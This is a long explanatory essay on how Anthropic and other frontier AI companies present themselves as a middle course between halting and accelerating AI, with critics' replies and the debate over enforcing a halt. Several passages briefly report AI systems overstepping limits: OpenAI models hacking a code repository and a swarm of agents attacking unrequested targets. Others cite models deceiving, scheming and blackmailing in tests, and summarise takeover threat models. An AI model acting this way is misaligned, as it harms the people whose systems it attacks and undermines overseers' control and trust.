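# How frontier AI companies present themselves as the reasonable middle between halting and accelerating AI

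## Halting, regulating or accelerating AI: the positions and who holds them

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree sharply about whether anyone should be building more capable models now, and on what conditions. Some want the work to stop until developers can show that it is safe. Some expect it to continue and want governments to require testing, disclosure and legal liability. Others want it to go as fast as possible. The companies, Anthropic above all, describe their own policies as the reasonable course between stopping and accelerating.

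Much of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outdo every human at nearly every mental task, and about how suddenly it might arrive. The usual reason for expecting it to come suddenly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement makes them better at finding the next one, and human researchers no longer set the speed. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1966. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt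 development before any system can start the loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears the same loop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legal speed limits to keep it from running in full.

### Halting

Halt advocates want the development of more capable general AI paused or banned until developers can show that it is safe. They criticize the companies on the abolitionist ground that nobody should be building superintelligent AI under present conditions. But they differ a good deal on what exactly to stop and for how long.

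The best-known demand, and the mildest, came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). The institute's staff had drafted it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it wanted a handful of racing companies to use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It was not seeking a ban on AI research or the withdrawal of products already on sale. It cited a precedent from genetics, where scientists halted recombinant-DNA experiments and then wrote rules for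 them at the Asilomar conference of 1975. The institute also guessed that the labs would like a pause but felt unable to take one while their rivals kept going.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an open-ended pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, lasting until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If the safety problem can't be solved, the group says, the pause should never end. It would accept individual countries acting first, but it doubts that any country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long on its own. It therefore ultimately wants a treaty among all members of the United Nations, with an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes. The pause would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

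Scher and colleagues have worked out in most detail what a long halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and approves and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The halt could last for decades, during which people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean forgone benefits, the loss of the American lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will does not yet exist. They insist on a coordinated halt because they estimate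 that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for a conditional pause, in which states, including the United States and China, would agree now to halt potentially unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. Development would continue until then, so the pause depends heavily on who decides when that point has been reached.

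A ban on superintelligence is different again, because it targets a future technology and leaves most of today's industry alone. The main call for one, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, was launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories, now more than 71,000, want development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. ControlAI, which lobbies legislators in Britain and the United States, wants the same kind of prohibition worldwide. It opposes moratoriums on data centres because, it argues, they do nothing about the risk of extinction.

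So an objection to one of these demands may not apply to the others. A critic can fairly say that a six-month pause is too short to solve anything, and MIRI would agree. A company can also accept a conditional pause while rejecting an immediate one. Under a ban on superintelligence, it can keep releasing products as long as its models stay below the banned level.

### Regulating

Reformist critics accept continued development and ask for better safeguards, disclosure, testing or regulation. The most visible of these critics are legislators. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), New York's law on frontier AI requires labs to set security protocols for severe risks such as bioterrorism, review their safety every year and undergo third-party audits. California has a similar, weaker law. In July 2026, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced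 an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into a major repository of computer code. The bill would let the federal government order dangerous systems to be shut down. Moran stated the reformist premise, that "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should", in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

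Some reformers also want to slow AI development. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) speak for the lawmakers behind the New York, Illinois and California laws. They called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping them, and to let outsiders verify it.

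Support for halting AI also overlaps with support for regulating it. In Britain, more than a hundred parliamentarians support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Russell signed the call to prohibit superintelligence but denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense". In a comment printed by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he describes it as a requirement of adequate safety measures. He has a point, but a safety test that nobody can yet pass works as a halt.

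### Accelerating

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, with little or no safety regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made the fullest case for this. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, he calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". He argues that human intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, from health to income, so technology that augments it will too. He dismisses the fear of extinction as a category error, on the grounds that software has no goals and is not alive. Using terms from the politics of Prohibition, he divides supporters of restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely want them, and "bootleggers", who profit from them. He says the bootleggers usually win, because large firms end up writing the rules and shutting out competitors. Four months later, in a manifesto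 quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called preventing AI that would have saved people "a form of murder".

Vox also places the investor Garry Tan in this camp and, more loosely, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. In the more ordinary version of the view, as Vox reports it, delay is the greater danger because people are already dying from cancer, Alzheimer's disease and poverty, while future deaths from AI are hypothetical.

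David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chair of the president's science advisory council, fits the description less well. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Yet when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in favour of slowing down in September 2026, he invited them to do so. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he rejected a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and a government approval process. He argued that product liability already disciplines the companies. People in every camp invoke liability. PauseAI wants to hold developers liable for crimes committed with their systems, partly because it would slow them down, while Sacks cites liability as a reason to have no regulator.

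### One line, or several

Journalists and companies often arrange these positions along a single line. Vox, for example, puts "accelerationists" at one pole, "doomers" at the other and the industry's leaders at points in between. This picture has some support. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. The two conclusions flatly contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on AI's effect on human relationships. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but on whether AI might end humanity they do seem to form two sides, which disagree mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values.

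But that line measures how much danger people expect, not what they want done. Vox defines doomers as people who think extinction is all but certain unless someone radically constrains AI. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, so their policy doesn't depend on near-certainty. They also quote an estimate by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. He could therefore share a halt advocate's forecast and still reject a halt. The word "doomer", mostly a pejorative, obscures this difference by combining a prediction with a policy.

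Some critics are hard to place on a line between halting and accelerating AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that when the 2023 letter appeared, researchers who study the harms AI already does objected that it gave too much attention to speculative risks. These researchers work on discrimination, the treatment of workers, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few firms. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat them as a third group, and compare a text from the Distributed AI Research Institute with one from MIRI and one by Andreessen. The institute's researchers would refuse harmful systems even where they are technically feasible, a position that sounds close to halting, but they do not fear superintelligence and want communities to build other kinds of technology instead. Many of these critics think talk of extinction helps the companies.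 Bristow and colleagues list among its benefits that it makes products sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and draws regulators away from copyright and privacy.

Some people want to accelerate certain kinds of AI and halt others. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the superintelligence statement, wants society to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases, but never to build autonomous machines smarter than humans. A scale from slow to fast can't represent his position without at least one more axis, for which kinds of AI to build.

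These positions also change. In March 2026, Vox placed OpenAI and Google closer to the accelerationist end than Anthropic. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) were reporting in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that all three companies had pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and about fifteen colleagues left OpenAI and, in 2021, founded Anthropic. According to Vox, they left because they thought Altman was putting speed ahead of safety. Anthropic makes and sells the Claude models, which are among the most capable in the world, and has been publicly listed since November 2026.

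That gives Anthropic a commercial interest in how legislators, customers and investors see its policy. Karpf (2026) made this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* while the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, had had two consecutive profitable quarters and was, in his judgement, winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wanted to slow. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he does not think the industry should set the pace.

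Amodei uses a theory he calls the race to the top to answer the charge that a company worried about AI should not be racing at all. He argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially pulls its rivals towards its own standards. It publishes safety techniques that others can copy. Its good practices attract talented people, so competitors must match them to recruit, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own recollection, and he does not name the practices or the companies. Anthropic also argues, according to Vox, that only a company with the most powerful models can find their faults in time.

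Amodei denies that the theory means building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. But he admits "a real tension" in it, because Anthropic influences its rivals most when it leads, and "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes the company's record vindicates the strategy, even counting its mistakes. To a halt advocate, the admission matters more than his view of the record, since each advance that gives Anthropic influence over its competitors also gives them something to catch up with.

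The theory also makes Anthropic's motives hard to judge. If it is right, Anthropic should cultivate a reputation for responsibility because that reputation is what influences other companies, but a company that cared only about sales and recruitment would cultivate the same reputation.

Middle positioning means presenting one's policy as moderate by describing it as between two extremes. Anyone can do this sincerely, and a policy between two others may well be the best one. Amodei says he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whatever its motive, a company that positions itself this way could weaken the pressure for further reform by adopting enough reformist demands in a form it can accept. It could also teach legislators and the public to see a halt as an extreme that sensible people avoid, so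 that halting is no longer seriously discussed.

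## How Anthropic describes itself as standing between two extremes

Since at least October 2023, Amodei has described Anthropic on podcasts, on television and in long essays as standing between two extremes, though not always the same two. Four of his statements, made over three years, show how much of that description has changed.

### The Logan Bartlett podcast, October 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the development and release of its models to safeguards. Amodei explained the policy on the Logan Bartlett podcast on 6 October by describing a spectrum. He said people at one end wanted to build and release AI as fast as possible. People at the other end found it "really scary", and the most extreme of them wanted to stop building it, indefinitely or for a specified time. He had some sympathy with both ends but thought neither made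 much sense.

Amodei named nobody in this passage, but listeners could have recognized the Future of Life Institute, which had asked that March for a six-month stop. He put this much milder request in the same category as an indefinite halt. He also attributed a goal (progress) to one side and only a feeling (fear) to the other, although the institute had explained what the six months were for. Still, he was speaking unscripted, and the policy he was promoting did fall between the two extremes, because a company that makes its next model conditional on safeguards is neither stopping now nor going as fast as it can.

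### The Big Technology interview, July 2025

By the summer of 2025, Amodei was arguing mainly with people who wanted less regulation. He had written in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had accused him of thinking AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Big Technology (2025) described these disputes in a profile of Amodei. Near the end of the accompanying podcast interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he criticized both the opponents of regulation and those who want to halt AI (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025).

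On one side, he saw "a cadre of people who are just doomers", who say they know that nobody can build AI safely. He had looked at their arguments and found them "gobbledygook". He thought it made sense that the models carry dangers, even to humanity as a whole, but he rejected the idea that anyone could "kind of logically prove" that there is no way to make them safe. On the other side, he saw people with $20 trillion of capital who wanted no regulation for ten years and claimed that anyone worried about safety just wanted to control the technology. He called both positions "intellectually and morally unserious".

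Again he named nobody at either pole, but one side was much easier to identify than the other. The ten-year moratorium was a real proposal, and the accusation about control was close to Huang's, which Kantrowitz had put to him earlier in the conversation. On the other side, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has published what he regards as a proof that aligning AI (making it reliably pursue what people intend) is impossible. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and probably the best-known pessimist, thinks the problem has a solution and that nobody is close to having it. He wrote in 2022 that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

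Amodei described the position between the two camps as behaving thoughtfully and honestly and being willing to go against one's own interest. He said he was trying, imperfectly, to live up to this. Readers have to infer the policy from the rest of the interview, where he talked about investing in safety research, publishing it, and supporting export controls on chips.

### "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026

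At the start of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to discuss AI's dangers without "doomerism", to acknowledge uncertainty, and to intervene "as surgically as possible".

He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and helped polarize the issue of AI risk. He contrasts these people with the many who have studied the risks soberly for years, but he names no one in either group and does not say which extreme actions he means.

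Amodei's advice to intervene surgically applies to laws. He considers voluntary measures by companies an easy choice, but laws can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, so he wants them to be simple and to impose no more burden than necessary. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, once there is stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. He writes of the people who doubt the risks that "there is some chance they are right!" and treats that possibility as a reason for restraint, but he makes no similar allowance for people who think the danger is much greater than he does.

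Amodei also describes two opposing positions on whether AI systems might turn against people. The first is that they can't, because developers train them to do what humans ask, and nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner murdering people. In a footnote, he attributes this view to Yann LeCun and says he doesn't think it is a straw man. He answers it with evidence that models have already deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests.

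The opposite position, which Amodei says many doomers hold, is that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. On this view, developers train a model to pursue many goals in many environments, and because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, the model learns to seek power in general and carries the habit into the real world at humanity's expense. Amodei objects that its holders mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He says the argument assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing.

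Between these positions he places a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic one. In this version, AI systems develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of those behaviours will be persistent and some destructive. He argues that in a capable enough system this combination could threaten humanity, and his argument doesn't depend on any particular account of power-seeking. At the end of the essay he turns to policy and calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable", mainly because rivals and authoritarian states would carry on.

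### "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026

The phrase that best fits Anthropic's self-description appeared eight months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): "We have sought a middle way." Amodei presents the two extremes as courses of action and does not attribute them to anyone. He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He places the race to the top between these extremes.

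The race to the top is a slightly odd midpoint between not building and building too fast, because it is a theory about influence rather than a moderate speed. But Amodei then says that the old approach no longer suffices and that companies must now slow down. He proposes pacing, which he says does not mean halting model training. He at least answers an identifiable demand when he links to the 2023 open letter and says that pausing or slowing "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from.

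The same weekend, Amodei gave CBS an interview, which 龙 reported in Chinese in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Amodei called the situation a warning signal, but no reason to panic or to shut everything down. The interviewer asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. He answered that a complete ban was the wrong direction because people would never get the medical breakthroughs. This is one of the few times he has contrasted his position with a specific proposal to halt AI, and he did so because the interviewer raised it.

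### The technique and its exceptions

Amodei uses the same technique in all four statements. He names two opposing positions and describes each through its weakest proponents or through proponents he doesn't name. He claims to share the concerns of both sides and places Anthropic's policy between them.

Anthropic probably persuades people most by sharing both sides' concerns. In the Big Technology interview, Dario Amodei said that he had warned about the dangers more than anyone else in the industry, and also that Anthropic probably appreciates the benefits "more than anyone". He often tells the story of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that became 95% curable within a few years. According to Big Technology, his father's death led him to move from physics to biology, and the difficulty of biology then led him to AI, so there is no reason to think he tells the story just for effect.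 But it makes people at each extreme look as if they care about only one thing. Halt advocates would dispute that, since Scher and colleagues count the forgone benefits among the drawbacks of their treaty, and PauseAI would exempt AI that diagnoses cancer.

Outside readers quickly noticed this positioning. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* summarized the 2025 interview as an attack on "extreme positions". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* described Amodei as presenting himself in the January essay as the adult in the room, on a middle path between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. Quartz called the same essay "a positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company voicing its worries publicly.

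The technique does not explain everything he says, however. In July 2025 he dismissed the belief that safety is impossible, but he did not dismiss halting. Earlier in the same conversation he had said that if models became much more powerful while alignment techniques stayed where they were, he would tell everyone, including China, to stop building them. This conditional support for a halt puts him closer to some halt advocates than his language about them suggests.

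Amodei's position isn't always midway between the two extremes. In the January essay, he sides with the pessimists on whether AI might turn against people, though he disagrees with them about how likely it is. In another footnote, he calls the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had suggested giving up whole areas of technology twenty-five years earlier, too pessimistic but prescient and compassionate. Joy was writing about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, so Amodei could praise him without conceding much, but the praise does show that he doesn't regard everyone who proposes stopping as a fanatic.

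### How critics read the January essay

*The Adolescence of Technology* drew the most detailed criticism, much of it from people who share Amodei's fear of catastrophe. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long commentary in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay "an asymmetric bothsidesism in a situation that is very clearly asymmetric the other way". He meant that it claims a sensible middle position but saves its harshest labels for the more worried side, when in his view the other side has behaved far worse. He blames the backlash on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, who themselves talk in quasi-religious terms, as when Marc Andreessen called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He answers the complaint about science fiction by noting that Amodei opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and that any accurate account of powerful AI will sound like science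 fiction.

Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that the essay narrows the range of actions people feel able to discuss, by attacking anyone who speaks too plainly or sounds too weird. He also doubts its appeal to surgical regulation, since Anthropic had used similar arguments against SB 1047, a California bill he thought was already quite surgical. He does think people worried about AI have made mistakes, including the 2023 pause letter and several proposed laws that would have applied to models that were too small. He liked much of the essay, and it slightly raised his opinion of Anthropic.

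Harlan Stewart of MIRI saw in it a messaging strategy that he says the whole industry has used for two years. Mowshowitz quotes his account, which has four parts:

1. Companies caricature their critics as crazy, without specifying which critics they mean, so that they can always deny having meant a particular one.
2. They dismiss critics' arguments as too theoretical, and define empirical evidence so narrowly that the only way to get any is to push ahead.
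3. They reverse the burden of proof, so that critics must show that a project will destroy the world before its developers will change course.
4. They predict superhuman AI within years, yet suggest that this leaves enough time to make it safe by trial and error.

The first part describes the passage on doomerism exactly. The second has some support, since Amodei calls the pessimists' reasoning "overly theoretical", although he takes laboratory evidence of misbehaving models very seriously. The third is only half right. Amodei writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to bear significant costs, and he asks for stronger evidence only before governments impose costs on others. A halt advocate will reply that the public also bears the risk of going ahead and hasn't agreed to it. Amodei has since changed his position on the fourth. In January he thought powerful AI might be only one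 or two years away and still hoped that safety research would produce results in time. By September he was arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the main message of Amodei's essay but objected that it treated two groups as one. He accepted that some people argue for very high risk in a sensationalist way, but said a person can also reach a high estimate soberly. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at roughly 40%. He doubts that present methods would control systems vastly more capable than humans, and he thinks such systems might arrive quickly once AI does AI research. This reasoning isn't religious, and the essay does little to answer it. Greenblatt worried that the essay was arguing against "weak men", meaning real opponents who are not the best representatives of their side.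 That term fits better than "straw man" because the sensationalist accounts presumably exist.

The straw man charge is stronger, however, against the phrase "monomaniacally focused". MIRI called this idea a common misconception about the classic case for AI risk and cited an explanation by Yudkowsky. According to him, writers on the subject often imagine a superintelligence with a single goal, such as making paperclips, because one goal is easier to explain. That system would choose whichever action led to the most expected paperclips. A system with a hundred goals would instead maximize a weighted sum, such as twice the expected paperclips plus three times the expected staples, and so on. The outcome for humans would be the same, because power and resources are as useful for many goals as for one.

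That rebuts "single" and "narrow", but not the rest of Amodei's objection. Yudkowsky's example still has a system coherently maximizing something, and Amodei doubts that training produces minds of that kind. Mowshowitz answers that a sufficiently advanced AI would lose its psychological complexity as it lost its limitations, and that even a system with no interest in maximizing would recognize that power is useful. The two sides therefore disagree about what very capable models will be like. A reader who had only Amodei's version would think the pessimists had overlooked the complexity of today's models.

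Parts of Amodei's essay counter some of the criticism. He credits the sober majority of people who think about risk, says prophecies of salvation are as unhelpful as prophecies of doom, and calls it absurd to shrug off the danger. In the 2025 interview he was harsher on accelerationists than on anyone else, describing dollar signs in investors' eyes and Twitter enthusiasts whose brains are full of adrenaline. One critic saw the treatment of pessimists as a political move to make Anthropic look like a reasonable middle ground, but did not strongly object to it and only thought there were better ways of doing it.

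Amodei's intended audience may also explain much of this positioning. Mowshowitz thinks he was writing for people who know the basics and haven't thought much about the risks. Such readers might be more willing to listen to someone who first makes clear that he isn't a crank. This seems to have worked on at least one of them, a Lawfare writer who recommended Amodei's humility about the technology to legislators. But it hurts the people he distances himself from, some of whom want to reach the same readers.

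### Three tests of sincerity

A company can use a rhetorical technique and still believe what it says. To tell whether it places itself in the middle as a strategy or simply because that is what it thinks, one can ask whether it describes the two extremes accurately, whether its position stays the same when the extremes shift, and whether it gives up anything to hold that position.

Amodei describes the people who dismiss the danger fairly accurately, but his account of halt advocates is much less accurate. He names LeCun among the dismissers, and Andreessen's argument that software has no goals and isn't alive is close to the view he attributes to them. Scher and colleagues' case for a halt does not depend on catastrophe being inevitable, and their draft treaty, which sets numerical limits on training, was available before he wrote the January essay. Amodei also leaves out conditional plans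 like the one Eli Lifland (2026) proposes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation over an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

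Amodei may have described the pessimists badly by honest mistake. He says that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat theories about these systems turn out wrong, and someone who believes that may not read the theories patiently. But this can't explain why he leaves out the pessimists in his own company. Greenblatt pointed out that some members of Anthropic's alignment team also think the risk is much higher than Amodei does. Amodei's descriptions have improved since January. In the November 2026 sequel, which Lifland was answering, he gives reasons for rejecting a pause and says nothing about the temperament of the people who want one.

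Amodei says that Anthropic does not change its position when the two extremes move. In a footnote to the January essay, he writes that it argued cautiously for judicious, evidence-based measures when talk of AI risk was popular, and that it does the same now that such talk is unpopular. What he said in 2025 supports this. He spoke more about danger even though politics had shifted towards speed, whereas a company that only wanted to stay in the middle would have said less.

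Amodei has been less consistent about slowing down. In August 2025 he told the businessman John Collison, in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that stopping or pausing was "just not possible". He preferred safety measures that would slow the technology slightly or not at all, which he compared to accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% as insurance. In January 2026 he still thought slowing AI substantially was untenable. In September he wrote, in bold type, "We must slow the pace", because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Either reason could honestly change someone's mind. But pressure to slow or halt AI had also grown, with employees of AI companies publishing an open letter calling for pacing and members of Congress proposing an outright ban. A company trying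 to stay in the middle would have moved the same way at about the same time, so the September change could reflect either Amodei's stated reasons or an effort to keep that position.

Amodei has continued to reject an immediate halt, while Anthropic has always left open a conditional one. As a reader of the Collison interview pointed out, the company's "Core Views on AI Safety" said in March 2023 that it might become necessary to halt AI progress. Amodei's remark about telling even China to stop reflects the same thinking. He gives this possibility more attention at some times than at others. In the November 2026 sentence rejecting a pause, which Lifland quotes, the promise to stop if safety proved impossible appears only in a parenthesis.

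By mid-2025 Huang, OpenAI and some US officials were criticizing Amodei for his warnings, and he pointed out that Anthropic was worth $60 billion while the capital backing acceleration was perhaps $20 trillion. He says that Anthropic's reports on its models, which often run to hundreds of pages, take effort that could have gone into commercial advantage. He told CBS that people mock him online almost every day because the company's biological safeguards get in the way of biology students, and that he would rather be mocked than learn that someone had used Claude to kill people. In the November sequel he adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true of some occasions but not others.

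These setbacks have not crippled Anthropic. Its annualized revenue roughly tripled between March and July 2025, during the feuds. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf observed that Amodei was very concerned about AI and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns, however sincere, cannot be aligned with his self-interest.

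The sacrifices Amodei lists all come from being more cautious than an accelerationist would be, and they are decent evidence that he believes what he says about the danger. He may be just as sincere in rejecting a halt, but the same test cannot show it, because that position has required no sacrifice from Anthropic and allows the company to keep training and selling models.

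## The case Anthropic makes against halting, and the replies

Anthropic argues against halting, though often briefly. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, Dario Amodei called AI's progress "inexorable" and wrote that people can't stop the bus but can steer it. That August, he told John Collison that a pause wasn't possible because rival countries would keep building AI and he would be up against trillions of dollars of capital. His fullest argument takes up a few paragraphs near the end of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. That November, he made the case in one sentence, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely.

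Those are mainly reasons for thinking a halt undesirable. Whether it is feasible is a separate question, and someone who thought a halt desirable but infeasible would work on making it feasible. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing only for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, leans that way. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably restrain AI development quite a lot as systems became powerful enough to transform society, and he sees the hard questions as practical ones.

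### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

In January, Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation, and that if one company doesn't build it, others will nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. AI has so much economic and military value that he couldn't see how to persuade them to stop without a real means of enforcement. He added that because so much money is at stake, American policymakers had rejected most of the measures Anthropic wanted, even though they were modest.

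Enforcement is the central problem. The analyst Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking scattered computing resources, private data centres and algorithmic research around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities. Carlsmith adds that a halt would probably weaken with time, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily see researchers inventing better algorithms, and each better algorithm makes any hidden chips more useful. He also points out that stopping everyone is easier than running a system that lets safety research continue and approves new models once they are safe. Countries might have to share their algorithms to make such a system work, and few would want to.

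But if powerful AI takes little more than data and computation, then whoever controls chips controls AI. Amodei relies on this himself when he proposes holding autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. He describes export controls on chips as simple and mostly effective. Carlsmith thinks control over chips could also help restrain AI development in general, because frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around such control. The treaty would need China's consent, while export controls don't. Still, Amodei's remarks on chips reduce his claim to a weaker one, that governments could enforce a halt for some time but don't want to.

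What governments want can change. Carlsmith thinks political will might shift dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, said in July 2025 that getting the world to slow down would be extremely hard, but he cited nuclear non-proliferation as an example of countries managing something similar. Amodei's record also counts against treating the politics as fixed. In January he argued from the same premises that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, and eight months later he was asking for one. The recipe for building AI had not become more complicated in the meantime, and AI had not become less valuable. A complete halt requires more of every participant than a slowdown does, so it may still be out of reach, but these premises alone don't establish that.

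Nate Soares of MIRI thinks a company that cites the race as its excuse has to do everything possible to change the circumstances. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to change the circumstances. Amodei can point to years of lobbying for export controls and regulation and, since September, to his call for coordination with China. Soares would reply that this falls well short of everything possible.

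### Authoritarian states

Amodei's second objection to a halt is his fear that if democracies stop, authoritarian states will overtake and subjugate them. He admits that this need to stay ahead is "in genuine tension" with taking the time to build AI carefully. He proposes using export controls to widen the democracies' lead, then giving up part of that lead to build more carefully.

This is a serious argument against a halt in the democracies alone. It counts against a halt meant to include China only if China would refuse to join or would cheat, so it depends on the argument about enforcement. It also assumes that whoever builds powerful AI first will be able to control it. If American developers built such a system before China did and then lost control of it, being first would not protect anyone.

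The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, uses the American lead to argue for the opposite policy. Lifland, who wrote its reply to Amodei's November essay, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so slowing down until its lead is gone wouldn't give it enough time, and it will probably need an agreement. He therefore wants negotiations with China to follow his proposed pause. If the talks failed, he would try to slow China down as American development resumed.

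This plan shares the premise that the United States shouldn't let China win, and depends on a short pause giving up little of the American lead. China could defeat it by dragging out the talks while its companies caught up. If they need only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the pause would have to produce results quickly. Amodei has since softened the argument. In his November essay, he writes that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, which Mowshowitz notes with approval. That leaves the two sides disagreeing about how much of the lead to give up for precautions, and a brief halt is one such precaution.

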